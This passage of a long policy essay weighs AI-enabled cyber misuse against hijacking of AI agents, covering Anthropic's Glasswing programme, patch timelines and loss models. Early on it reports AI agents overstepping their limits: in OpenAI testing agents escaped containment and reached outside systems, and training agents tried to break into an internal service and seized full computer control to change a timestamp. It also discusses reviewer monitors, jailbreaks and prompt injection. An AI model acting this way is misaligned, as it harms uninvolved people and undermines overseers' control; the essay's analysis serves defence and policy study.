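Most of the known cases happened under conditions that make trouble more likely. The testers had switched off safeguards, asked the agents to hack something and given them a lot of time. OpenAI also ran far more agents at once than most companies would, and many of those agents had tasks they probably couldn't complete. An agent that updates spreadsheets with its safeguards on runs under very different conditions.

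After the attack, OpenAI tested how often models compromise the surrounding systems during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software its customers use. It also tested its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks an agent's riskier actions before they happen. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI examined.

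These results are encouraging, but OpenAI calls some of them preliminary, and a relative reduction is hard to interpret without the starting rate. If the rate fell from 10% of runs to 0.1%, a million runs would still produce about 1,000 incidents. Most customers would never give an agent a task as provocative as ExploitGym, so incidents should be rarer in practice, but customers also run agents far more often than any tester does.

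Some of OpenAI's own examples began with ordinary office work that had nothing to do with hacking. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it could not open. After a long search for alternatives, it tried to break into an internal service to get onto the internet, and failed. In another training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no setting for the time. The agent gave itself full control of the computer and changed the time. Broken links and missing settings are common in real offices, so agents will often meet similar obstacles there, even if they are better behaved.

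AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside tests, but such activity could have gone unnoticed. AISI and OpenAI learned much of what they know by reviewing detailed records of their agents' work, and few firms keep such records or have anyone to read them.

The Australian case doesn't fill this gap, since California counts it among the results of OpenAI's testing and development, but it does show that a test can harm people unconnected to it. Hugging Face is an AI company and hosted material related to ExploitGym, which at least helps explain why the agents went there. A government health database holds information about ordinary patients, who had no say in whether OpenAI's agents could reach the internet. The agency running such a database can't check another organisation's test environment or shorten its agents' runs, so it has to protect its records from a stray agent as it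 would from a criminal.

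## How is restricted access for defenders justified, and does it work?

Fixing an organisation's security flaws early makes it safer from both criminals and stray agents. Anthropic started Project Glasswing for this reason on 7 April 2026. It gave about 50 organisations its Mythos Preview model and withheld the model from the public. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the purpose as giving defenders "a window of time" to find and fix flaws before attackers get a model of similar ability.

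### The argument in four premises

The case for letting defenders go first runs as follows:

1. A model that is good at finding flaws is also good at exploiting them.
2. Attackers will soon have a model of similar ability, whatever any one developer does.
3. Defenders who get such a model first can repair their systems before attackers catch up.
4. Vetting keeps the model and its findings away from attackers in the meantime.

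If all four are true, a developer should give the model to defenders early and keep it from everyone else for a while.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use". That would be false if a developer could separate finding flaws from exploiting them, because it could then release the flaw-finding capability to everyone. Anthropic has partly separated the two. Since August 2026, companies that use its Claude Security product have been able to scan code they own with Mythos 5. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but they can't prompt the model during these scans, so they can't ask it for an exploit. Dual use is therefore a bigger problem for a model that users can prompt freely than for a product that returns only flaws and suggested fixes.

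The claim about attackers could be wrong in two ways. If attackers were still years behind, a developer could keep the model from almost everyone and let a few trusted teams repair important software slowly. If they already had equally good tools, restricting the model would only hold defenders back. Some critics think the second case is closer to the truth. A briefing for company boards from flyingpenguin (2026) argues that independent teams reproduced Mythos's showcase findings with cheap and open-weight models. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, writes on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over 8 to 10 months.

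Defenders could clearly find many flaws without Mythos, but it may still have helped. Confirming a flaw when you know roughly where it is is easier than finding it in a whole program, so we can't conclude much from the reproductions without knowing how much the teams told the models. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

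The claim about repair is false if finding flaws was never the slow part, or if customers install patches too late. Vetting fails if an attacker gets access to an approved account, or if somebody leaks a list of unfixed flaws.

### What a five-month head start buys

Suppose defenders get a model five months before attackers get one as good. The defenders need one month to find a flaw and one month to write a patch. If their customers install the patch within two months, they are safe after four months, one month before the attackers catch up. If installation takes nine months, the customers are safe only after 11, and the attackers have six months to find and use the flaw.

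Even a late repair is worth something. If attackers had got the model on the same day as defenders and found the flaw at once, customers would have been exposed for 4 or 11 months. The head start reduces that exposure by its own length, until nothing is left:

exposure = time to find + time to fix + time to install − head start

This calculation is too optimistic, because attackers can also learn from a published patch. Anyone who compares the program's code before and after the patch can see where the flaw was. This takes less ability than finding the flaw without the patch, and exploit_agent did it without human direction. In the example, the software's maker publishes the patch after two months, three months before attackers could have found the flaw themselves. The table shows how long customers would be exposed.

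| | Installation takes 2 months | Installation takes 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| No head start | 4 months | 11 months |
| Five-month head start, attackers learn nothing from patches | None | 6 months |
| Five-month head start, attackers exploit patches at once | 2 months | 9 months |

If attackers immediately exploit the flaws that patches reveal, the head start spares customers only the two months of exposure while defenders find and fix a flaw, and a longer head start would spare them no more. After that, their exposure depends on how quickly they install the patch. If attackers would never have found the flaw on their own, customers who are slow to install the patch may be worse off than if nobody had fixed it. Attackers don't always act immediately, but the campaign against PaperCut began four days after the flaws became public.

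A company that finds a flaw can temporarily withhold its description. Anthropic follows the industry convention, under which finders publish details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. Withholding the description slows attackers who rely on it, but the code changed by the patch is still visible, especially in open-source software, where anyone can read it. Flaws in hosted services are the easiest to handle because the provider can repair its own servers and customers have nothing to install.

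Actual times vary widely. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that high- and critical-severity bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such bugs Anthropic had reported, so the average probably reflects the bugs that were quickest to fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *Armadin Tests Find 88% of Severe Flaws Outside Vendor Advisories* mentions a vendor that took almost four months to issue an advisory for a flaw found by the security company Armadin. At that speed, finding and fixing a flaw would alone use up a five-month head start.

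Estimates of the head start vary too. The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* reports that when Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June, it warned that rivals could release comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. AISI's estimate for open-weight models implies a shorter head start, which for Mythos Preview would end between August and November 2026. If that is right, the head start that began in April has ended or soon will, and many of the repairs have not been made.

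### What Glasswing's partners have found

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50. The new partners are in more than 15 countries and include providers of energy, water, healthcare and communications. Partners look for flaws in their own systems. Anthropic also scans open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. The partners have found far more flaws, but outsiders can check much more of the open-source work.

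In the first month, partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Its staff considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Mythos Preview also helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

By July, partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic's own scanning added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total have so far been rated high or critical.

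The partners' total comes from a survey. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), it draws on 33 reports, and organisations sorted their findings differently, so one company may count five vulnerabilities where another counts one. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Scaling from 33 reports to about 200 partners would give a factor of six, so the estimate is reasonable only if the other partners found nearly as much on average. But partners with impressive results may have been more willing to report them, and organisations that joined in June had less time to find anything.

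Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, an Italian news report, puts the number of fixes at just over 9,300, or about 7% of the flaws found. The true share is higher if some organisations reported what they found but not what they fixed. But even if it were much higher, most of the known flaws would still be unfixed while attackers' models are catching up.

### The open-source record

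Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard shows what happened to the open-source findings at each stage. The table compares the dashboard's November counts with the May counts reported in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
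| Judged to be real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, while the number without one tripled from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Many of those reports were recent, so more patches should follow. Anthropic also knows of confirmed flaws that it has not reported, because it and the outside firms lack the capacity. It warns that a released patch may not be widely installed.

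Critics have used a lower count. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says that maintainers have fixed only 217 flaws, and Poireault (2026) repeats the number in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. As Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing*, a German analysis, 217 covers only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, even if they never replied to the report. The higher figure is the better measure of repairs, but the criticism that repair is slow still applies.

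VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly numbered flaws it attributes to Anthropic. It treats this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the low number could also mean that the repairs worked, since attackers have less use for a flaw that everyone has patched.

Outside firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but they have reviewed only about a sixth of the total. Echo, a software supply-chain security company, points out that Anthropic was unlikely to have picked that sample at random, so the rest may be worse. Anthropic also counts a flaw as real if someone had already reported it or if the maintainer sees no need to fix it. The severity ratings are even less certain. Of the findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical and that people had assessed by May, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were confirmed as high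 or critical.

Results can look much worse to a maintainer, as they did for curl. SecurityWeek reports that Mythos produced five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, but that three were known issues described in its documentation and one was an ordinary bug. Anthropic later sent curl more reports. Of the 34 that curl has published, its developers decided 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had not yet assessed nine, according to VulnCheck. They therefore confirmed 24% of the 25 they had assessed. We can't estimate the rate for other programs from one unusually well-tested program, but the curl results show that an individual project shouldn't expect the 94.2% rate.

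### Results from European defenders

OpenAI has given its cyber models to NATO's communications agency, Ukraine's digital ministry, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. This shows that its staff rely on the models, but it doesn't measure what they achieved with them. Ukraine's ministry uses Daybreak to find flaws in civilian infrastructure and to develop and test fixes.

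Some of the European results are more concrete. ENISA found four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have published fixes. In November, ENISA and CERT-EU, the EU institutions' emergency response team, described a review that used several frontier models to look for flaws in 27 software projects. Maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws it found and confirmed 95% of them.

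This figure is better evidence of accuracy than Anthropic's 94.2%, because the software's maintainers did the checking. It doesn't cover findings they didn't assess, and a confirmed flaw may be minor or remain unfixed. The account comes from OpenAI, which supplied some of the models. The figure also combines results from all the models, so it doesn't show how well OpenAI's performed.

CERT Polska, the Polish response team, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software. Researchers directed the work and tested each finding on real devices. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they stopped attacks it had already observed. Since the attacks had begun before the defenders found the flaws, the model helped by speeding up the repair.

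These projects were small, and experts checked the findings before anyone had to act on them. Cornelißen reports a similar experience with his own scanning service. It reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, each with evidence that the maintainers could reproduce, and they have fixed 80% of them. Checking findings this carefully limits how many flaws a team can report, but a few reports that lead to fixes protect more people than many that wait in a queue.

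### Objections to choosing who goes first

Several maintainers told Anthropic in May that they had too much work, and some asked it to slow down. More reports don't help a project that can't keep up with the ones it has. Since 26 October, curl has required reports of low and medium severity to be made in public because so many were arriving, so attackers can now read them at the same time as the developers.

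Anthropic can reply that the flaws exist whether or not anyone reports them. It asks outside firms to check many findings before reporting them, and some projects have requested the unchecked ones. It has also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations and set up a $35 million fund, made up of credits for using Claude, for repairs and better tools. The credits can pay for a model to draft patches, but they can't pay volunteers to check that the patches are safe. Money for reviewers would do more to speed up that check, which is the slowest step.

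Another objection is that a private company shouldn't decide who gets protected. The usual defence is that partners maintain widely used software, so their fixes also protect people outside Glasswing. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker build a convincing fake of a bank's website. The patch only protects devices on which it is installed.

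This defence works for shared software but not for software that an organisation writes for itself. In tests on its clients' live systems, Armadin found that advisories and other outside sources would have missed 88% of the severe weaknesses. Most of those were in the clients' own code, and others came from how the clients had set up bought products. Armadin sells such tests and doesn't disclose how many clients the figure covers, but the point is sound, because Microsoft's access to Mythos won't help a hospital find the flaws in a booking system it wrote itself.

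Small organisations and foreign ones were at a disadvantage from the start. ENISA was still negotiating access in June, two months after the launch. Anthropic has since reduced the problem. It lets partners share findings with outsiders, including regulators and open-source maintainers, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*. It is working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products, so customers can receive patches or alerts without passing the checks for direct access. The new Defense Access tier is also open to individuals. A small town's water company may still be unable to afford the product or have nobody to install the patches.

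Foreign defenders' access also depends on the US government, which used export controls in June to block the distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after receiving reports of a jailbreak (Fortune, *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI*, 2026). American companies can't promise the foreign defenders they vet that this won't happen again.

Anthropic also gains commercially from the programme. The Decoder notes that the company sells protection from the threat that Glasswing publicises. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the launch "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. A company can profit from a true warning, so Anthropic's motive matters less than whether anyone can check its claims.

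Outsiders can increasingly check Anthropic's open-source findings. Before it reveals a flaw, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details. When it later publishes those details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that they haven't changed. This stops Anthropic from altering its findings unnoticed, though not from listing weak ones. Nothing similar exists for the partners' 129,000 findings, so Schneier's complaint still applies to them.

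The chance of a leak grows with the number of partners. If each had a 0.5% chance of a serious leak in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be 22% with 50 partners and 63% with 200. The damage would depend on what leaked, since Anthropic can close a stolen account but can't recall a list of unfixed flaws. Such a list would save the thief the work of finding the flaws and would stay useful until customers had installed the patches. Partners should therefore protect their findings at least as carefully as their logins. Faster repairs would also make a leaked list less useful.

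Some approved defenders are also paid to attack systems. Escape, a security company in Anthropic's verification programme, says that developing offensive tools is its "whole platform". This is legitimate, because clients learn a lot from an authorised attack that succeeds. But the access such firms need leaves little protection against a dishonest firm. ETV Bharat reports that Opus 5.5 completed 67.6% of attack tasks with no safeguards, almost exactly its rate with Red Team Access. If a firm's tools later reach a customer who misuses them, Anthropic may not see it. Terms that require separate approval for client work reduce this risk, but only if firms obey them.

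### When safeguards get in a defender's way

Other critics think the restrictions are too tight. Their best-known example is Hugging Face, which used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the July attack on its systems.

According to its own disclosure, Hugging Face first sent its records of the attack to frontier models through commercial services. The records contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, and the model's agents reconstructed the attack from the records in hours rather than the usual days. Hugging Face noted that this also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials from leaving its systems.

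David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, used the case to argue against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models perform without trouble. He cited a claim that the open model Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The claim comes from a single developer and nobody has verified it.

Sacks has a point about tasks like reading an attack log. Open models already do them well, so blocking them on closed models slows defenders and barely hinders attackers. His argument doesn't extend to tasks that only the strongest closed models can do, such as crossing a hardened network, because attackers don't yet have a free substitute for those models. Hugging Face itself says its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

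The attackers in this case didn't benefit from an open model either, because they were OpenAI's own agents, which the company was running without classifiers. Hugging Face didn't know this when it wrote its disclosure, but its complaint that only the defender faced limits was accurate.

Vetted access is meant to solve this problem, and Anthropic's Defense Access covers the investigation of incidents. But it works only for organisations that apply in time, because Anthropic aims to answer applications within a few days, which would be too late if an attacker moves within hours. It also requires sending the records to the model's developer. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model checked and ready on their own computers before an incident. This is sensible for an organisation with the money and staff to do it, even one that also has vetted access, because the local model could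 handle the most sensitive data while the stronger model available through vetted access helps with repairs.

### Compared with the alternatives

Instead of vetting users, a developer with a dangerous new model can release it to everyone with safeguards, keep it to itself, or publish the weights.

| Policy | Who can use the model for defence | What attackers get | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
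| Vetted access | Approved organisations and individuals | Whatever leaks or approved users misuse | Yes, by closing accounts |
| General release behind safeguards | Anyone, for the work that the safeguards allow | Whatever gets past the safeguards | Yes, by tightening safeguards or withdrawing the model |
| Full withholding | Only the developer | Nothing from this model, unless someone steals it | Yes |
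| Open release | Anyone with enough computing power | The whole model | No |

General release reaches the small organisations that vetting leaves out. Anthropic's generally available models can review code, find flaws in a customer's own source code and patch known ones. In three weeks, Claude Security customers used one such model, Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as the open-source programme had recorded by November. As Anthropic points out, companies can fix their own code much faster than volunteers can handle outside reports. The comparison also suggests that giving a slightly weaker model to people who can fix the code can be more useful than giving the best model to people who can only report flaws.

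General release is dangerous because preventing misuse then depends entirely on the safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5 has the same underlying ability as Mythos 5 but blocks most cyber work, and the jailbreak reports in June show how quickly people can lose confidence in such blocks. A developer unsure of its safeguards has good reason to start with vetted users and widen access as the safeguards improve, which is roughly what Anthropic did.

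Withholding a model from everyone gives attackers the least help, but it also keeps defenders from using the time before another developer catches up, as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did on AISI's single tasks. If Anthropic had shown Mythos Preview to nobody, Mozilla would have had to look for its 271 flaws with a weaker model while rivals kept advancing. Full withholding makes sense for a short period of testing, or if a developer is confident that nobody else is close to matching its model.

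Open release helps defenders because they need no permission to use the model, they can keep their data on their own systems, and no company or government can cut them off. But openly releasing a frontier model completely removes their head start over attackers. In the earlier example, customers would be exposed from the day of release, for 4 months if they installed patches quickly and for 11 months if they did not. The harm shrinks as weaker open models catch up, because the release then adds less to what attackers already have. A developer who wants to publish weights can therefore reduce the harm by waiting until defenders have used a comparable model and installed the most important patches.

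## Which threat should come first, and for whom?

Keeping a strong model away from attackers doesn't help a firm whose email assistant follows instructions from strangers. Few organisations can deal fully with both threats, so developers, companies and governments each have to choose where to start. The choice depends on both the size of each threat and what the organisation can do about it.

### The threats on six measures

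| | Misuse | Agent compromise | What nobody has measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Many documented campaigns, some against hundreds of organisations | Fewer documented cases, most of which began with ordinary malware | The yearly number of either |
| Typical loss | Probably similar to an ordinary break-in | Stolen passwords and data, depending on the agent's permissions | The average loss from either |
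| Worst case | Long disruption to hospitals, power or other essential services | One shared component gives an attacker thousands of agents at once | The chance of either |
| Trend | Rising as models improve and tools get cheaper | Unclear, because newer models often resist better but firms give agents more to do | How many hostile inputs agents read |
| Who can act | Developers of hosted models, and every possible victim | Mainly the organisation that runs the agent | – |
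| What effort buys | Patching also stops attackers who don't use AI | Tighter permissions limit the loss even if the attack works | The cost of each measure against the losses it prevents |

The last column is the main obstacle to a confident ranking. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds no public source with complete data on how many large financial firms suffer breaches each year because of AI-enabled attacks. There are plenty of recorded incidents (Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, one of the sources it uses, covers more than 31,000 in 145 countries), but investigators often can't tell what role AI played. A stolen password looks the same whether a criminal got it with a phishing email that a model wrote or a hijacked agent leaked it.

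British national figures also don't separate misuse from agent compromise. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, and ITPro reports that 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant.

It is also hard to tell from loss figures how much AI has added to the cost of cybercrime. The FBI's complaint centre recorded $16.6 billion in losses from 859,532 complaints in 2024, or about $19,300 per complaint. That average covers all reported internet crime, and many victims never report. A broader estimate puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, but its 90% confidence interval spans a factor of ten, from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

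### An invented example

The usual way to compare risks like these is by expected loss, the average loss per year over many years:

expected loss = events a year × success rate × loss per success

Suppose a group of companies faces 20 AI-assisted attack campaigns a year and runs 10,000 agents, each of which reads five hostile inputs a year. These numbers are invented.

| | Events a year | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected loss |
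|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 20 campaigns | 10% | $5 million | $10 million |
| Agent compromise | 50,000 hostile inputs | 1% | $20,000 | $10 million |

The two threats have the same expected loss, but misuse would be harder to budget for because its losses vary more from year to year. If the events are independent, the group suffers about 500 hijackings every year and the total loss rarely strays far from $10 million, so it can budget for them as a retailer does for shoplifting. Misuse causes two successful attacks a year on average, but there is a 12% chance of none and a 4% chance of five or more, which would cost at least $25 million.

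If cheaper tools multiply the number of campaigns by five, the expected loss from misuse rises to $50 million, and misuse becomes the clear priority. A fivefold increase in the success rate or the loss per success would have the same effect.

A shared component can also concentrate losses in a single year. Suppose there are again 20 campaigns, but the hijackings are no longer independent, because a component that many agents use has a one-in-six chance each year of failing in 3,000 agents at once. The average is still 500 hijackings a year, so the expected loss is still $10 million and the threats still tie. But in a year when the component fails, the group loses $60 million.

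Owning more agents doesn't spread this risk. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, give a formula that shows why. Let q be the chance of a common failure and d the extra loss per agent, on average, when it happens. As the number of agents grows, the variance of the average loss per agent approaches

q(1 − q)d²

If failures were independent, the standard deviation of the loss per agent would approach zero as the number of agents grew. In the example, q is 1/6 and d is $6,000 ($60 million spread over 10,000 agents), so the standard deviation is about $2,200 per agent. With independent hijackings it would be about $45. An insurer could easily cover independent failures, but Xu and colleagues say it would need limits, reinsurance or a public backstop to cover failures common to many agents.

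A firm that could survive a $60 million loss can reasonably rank the threats by expected loss, but one that couldn't should deal with the shared component first, even though doing so doesn't save more on average.

### What the published models estimate

Researchers have tried to replace invented numbers like these with estimates. The most detailed attempt for misuse comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each one, they estimated the yearly loss as

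attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They did this once for a world where AI gives attackers negligible help, and again for attackers with full access to a capable model.

An attack fails if any necessary step fails, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. Small improvements at each step can therefore raise the overall chance considerably. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time. If AI raises each step to 90%, the attack succeeds 59% of the time.

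The estimates without AI come from incident data, threat reports and case studies, and an expert reviewed each estimate. Nobody has data on the effect of AI, so the researchers asked experts how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular benchmark task. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws. Of the 43 experts invited, nine took part, and they covered only one scenario, ransomware against small firms, which required about 50 estimates from each person. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model to simulate five experts with different backgrounds.

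According to the model, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, most for phishing by amateurs. No single factor of the four explained the increase across all scenarios. The estimated loss fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts, who thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers and who gave narrower ranges than the original estimates. Because the model multiplies its factors, small decreases in several of them can greatly reduce the estimated loss.

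The researchers had kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers noticeably, so seven out of nine isn't strong evidence that AI makes most cybercrime worse. Nor does it measure the share of all attacks that AI affects. The simulated experts are another weakness. In the ransomware scenario, where both groups gave estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts' figures implied a much larger increase in total loss, sometimes by more than a factor of ten.

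The model leaves out improvements in defence and assumes that safeguards don't stop attackers, both of which make misuse look worse than it is. But it also handles rare catastrophes poorly, which could make its estimates too low. The simulated experts may also have underestimated the number of attempts, since they expected the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure to limit it. A year later, VAPOR PANDA's agents attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The model is more useful for showing which assumptions people disagree about.

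In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) apply a similar method to the decision to release a model. They use the $500 billion estimate of worldwide cybercrime as a baseline, estimate how much harm a model would add, and multiply that added harm by a number that reflects who can use the model. The multiplier is 1 for a model that anyone can reach through a developer's service, lower for vetted access, and possibly higher for open weights. This lets them compare release policies in dollars. However, they chose the attack volumes, success probabilities and multipliers for illustration, and they say their evidence is weakest on how much each release policy matters.

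Even a small effect could be important because the baseline is large. If AI raised worldwide cybercrime by 1%, the extra cost would be about $5 billion a year, or between $1 billion and $10 billion across the range of the baseline estimate.

No comparable model seems to exist for hijacked agents. Xu and colleagues come closest, but they price losses from an agent's own mistakes, such as deleting a database. They treat each job as a separate risk, defined by the customer, the task and the record of the agent's actions, because the same AI model can be harmless in a test environment and ruinous in a bank. This reduced the average pricing error from about $17,700 to $569 per job on a set of artificial customers, which they had to use because insurers have no history of settled claims involving AI agents.

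Other insurance research has the same problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) gives a formula close to the one above, severity × probability × usage, but the industry has yet to develop the tables of frequencies it needs. The paper proposes simulating an agent's normal work and counting the failures instead. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) classifies the threats an insurer might cover, including hijacked goals and prompt injection, but does not price them. It lists one risk that could affect many customers at once, most businesses' dependence on a few companies' models. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) uses repeated simulation to study escapes through misconfiguration, like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

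A SaferAI-style model for hijacked agents would need the number of agents, the number of hostile inputs each one reads, the success rate and the loss per hijacking. Researchers have measured only the success rate in any detail, and only in tests. Published loss estimates therefore can't justify ranking agent compromise below misuse, because they give a rough figure for misuse and none for agent compromise. Even for ordinary attacks, *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) says that estimates of likelihood are still largely qualitative.

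### The case for misuse first

People who put misuse first usually start with the victims. A hospital that uses no agents avoids agent compromise, but criminals with a strong model can still attack it. The worst case of misuse is also more serious, because it includes physical harm and the loss of essential services. The NCSC considers it highly likely that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028, according to Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028*. The forecast is less alarming than the headline, because it would come true even if the malware did little damage. But even a fairly unsophisticated attack can have physical effects. In October 2026, hackers changed the refrigeration controls in French supermarkets and heated some units above 50°C.

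AI developers' own rules also focus on misuse. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold applies when a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional harm, and OpenAI's levels depend on which attacks a model can carry out. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic's current safety policy has no cyber threshold. Some companies have used numerical criteria. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that the AI company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of an attack. xAI defined a catastrophic event as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure.

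These thresholds show that developers take misuse seriously, but they are weak evidence that it is the larger threat. A developer controls who can use its model, so it makes sense for its rules to cover misuse. Tests can create a similar bias. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) says safety evaluations have made criminal misuse more prominent, which is partly because testers put so much work into measuring it.

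*The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), published in June by the Five Eyes cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, warned that frontier models would transform attack and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months." Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) links the statement to concern that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea may quickly catch up with American models. Haigh's December warning for the NCSC came after the Astra models succeeded on AISI's hardest range.

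The strongest argument for this position is that misuse may become harder to control later. Once attackers have an open-weight model of Astra's strength, no developer can withdraw it. By contrast, an organisation that neglects its agents this year can still restrict them next year, although it may suffer losses in the meantime.

### The case for agent security first

An organisation that runs agents has a different view because it has some control over the threat of agent compromise. It can immediately require approval before its email assistant sends messages, whereas it can't reduce the number of criminals who use AI.

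Many executives are worried about this. *Beware the poisoned prompt* (Collard, 2026) cites a World Economic Forum survey in which 87% of respondents named AI-related vulnerabilities, including prompt injection, as the fastest-growing cyber risk. Collard, who works for a security company, also cites a finding that 73% of AI systems assessed in security audits were open to prompt injection. The survey measures opinion, and a risk can grow quickly while remaining small. "AI-related vulnerabilities" may also cover much more than hijacked agents. The audit figure measures how many systems have the weakness, not how often attackers exploit it.

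Collard recommends limiting what an agent can do and keeping human approval for high-impact exceptions. This advice is stronger than her statistics, and it is useful even if they overstate the threat, because it also reduces the harm from a misconfigured agent.

Another reason to start early is that employees often adopt AI tools without permission. In Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*, Cynthia Overby of Rocket Software says that nearly half of workers use AI tools without their employer's approval, and that a third have given such tools company research or data. A company can't restrict an agent it doesn't know about. Listing agents is easier when there are 20 than when there are 2,000 and other systems depend on them.

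This position assumes that the agents matter, which is not always true. For a company whose only agent summarises public news, agent security is a minor issue, and an old server connected to the internet is probably far more dangerous.

### The case for ordinary security first

The third position puts neither threat first. According to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, most successful attacks still exploit known flaws, weak credentials and social engineering. Attackers who misuse a model look for these weaknesses, as do those who have hijacked an agent and want to extend their access. Fixing the weaknesses helps against both, and against criminals who use no AI. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, argues that AI has made it much faster to find and exploit "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long", and that it has not created new kinds of attack.

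The warnings that sound most like arguments for putting misuse first lead to the same advice. The Five Eyes agencies list five practical actions, which they write "are not new": reduce the number of exposed systems, patch faster, deal with unsupported systems, tighten access and prepare for incidents. Haigh's similar list includes passkeys, tested backups and the removal of old systems that nobody can patch or monitor. Infosecurity Magazine reports that he also acknowledges none of it is new.

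I give this argument more weight than either of the others, but it has two limits. Ordinary measures don't stop an injected instruction that uses the agent's normal permissions. Organisations have also heard the same advice for decades. Horne says that "we have collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap", and repeating the advice won't give a hospital the millions it needs to replace an old system. For organisations in that position, putting ordinary security first is mainly a spending decision.

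### How each threat feeds the other

A ranking can mislead if it treats the threats as independent. An attacker with a strong model still needs access to the victim's network, and an attacker with a stolen password still needs the skill to use it. A hijacked agent can supply both the access, through the credentials its owner gave it, and the skill, through the model it runs on.

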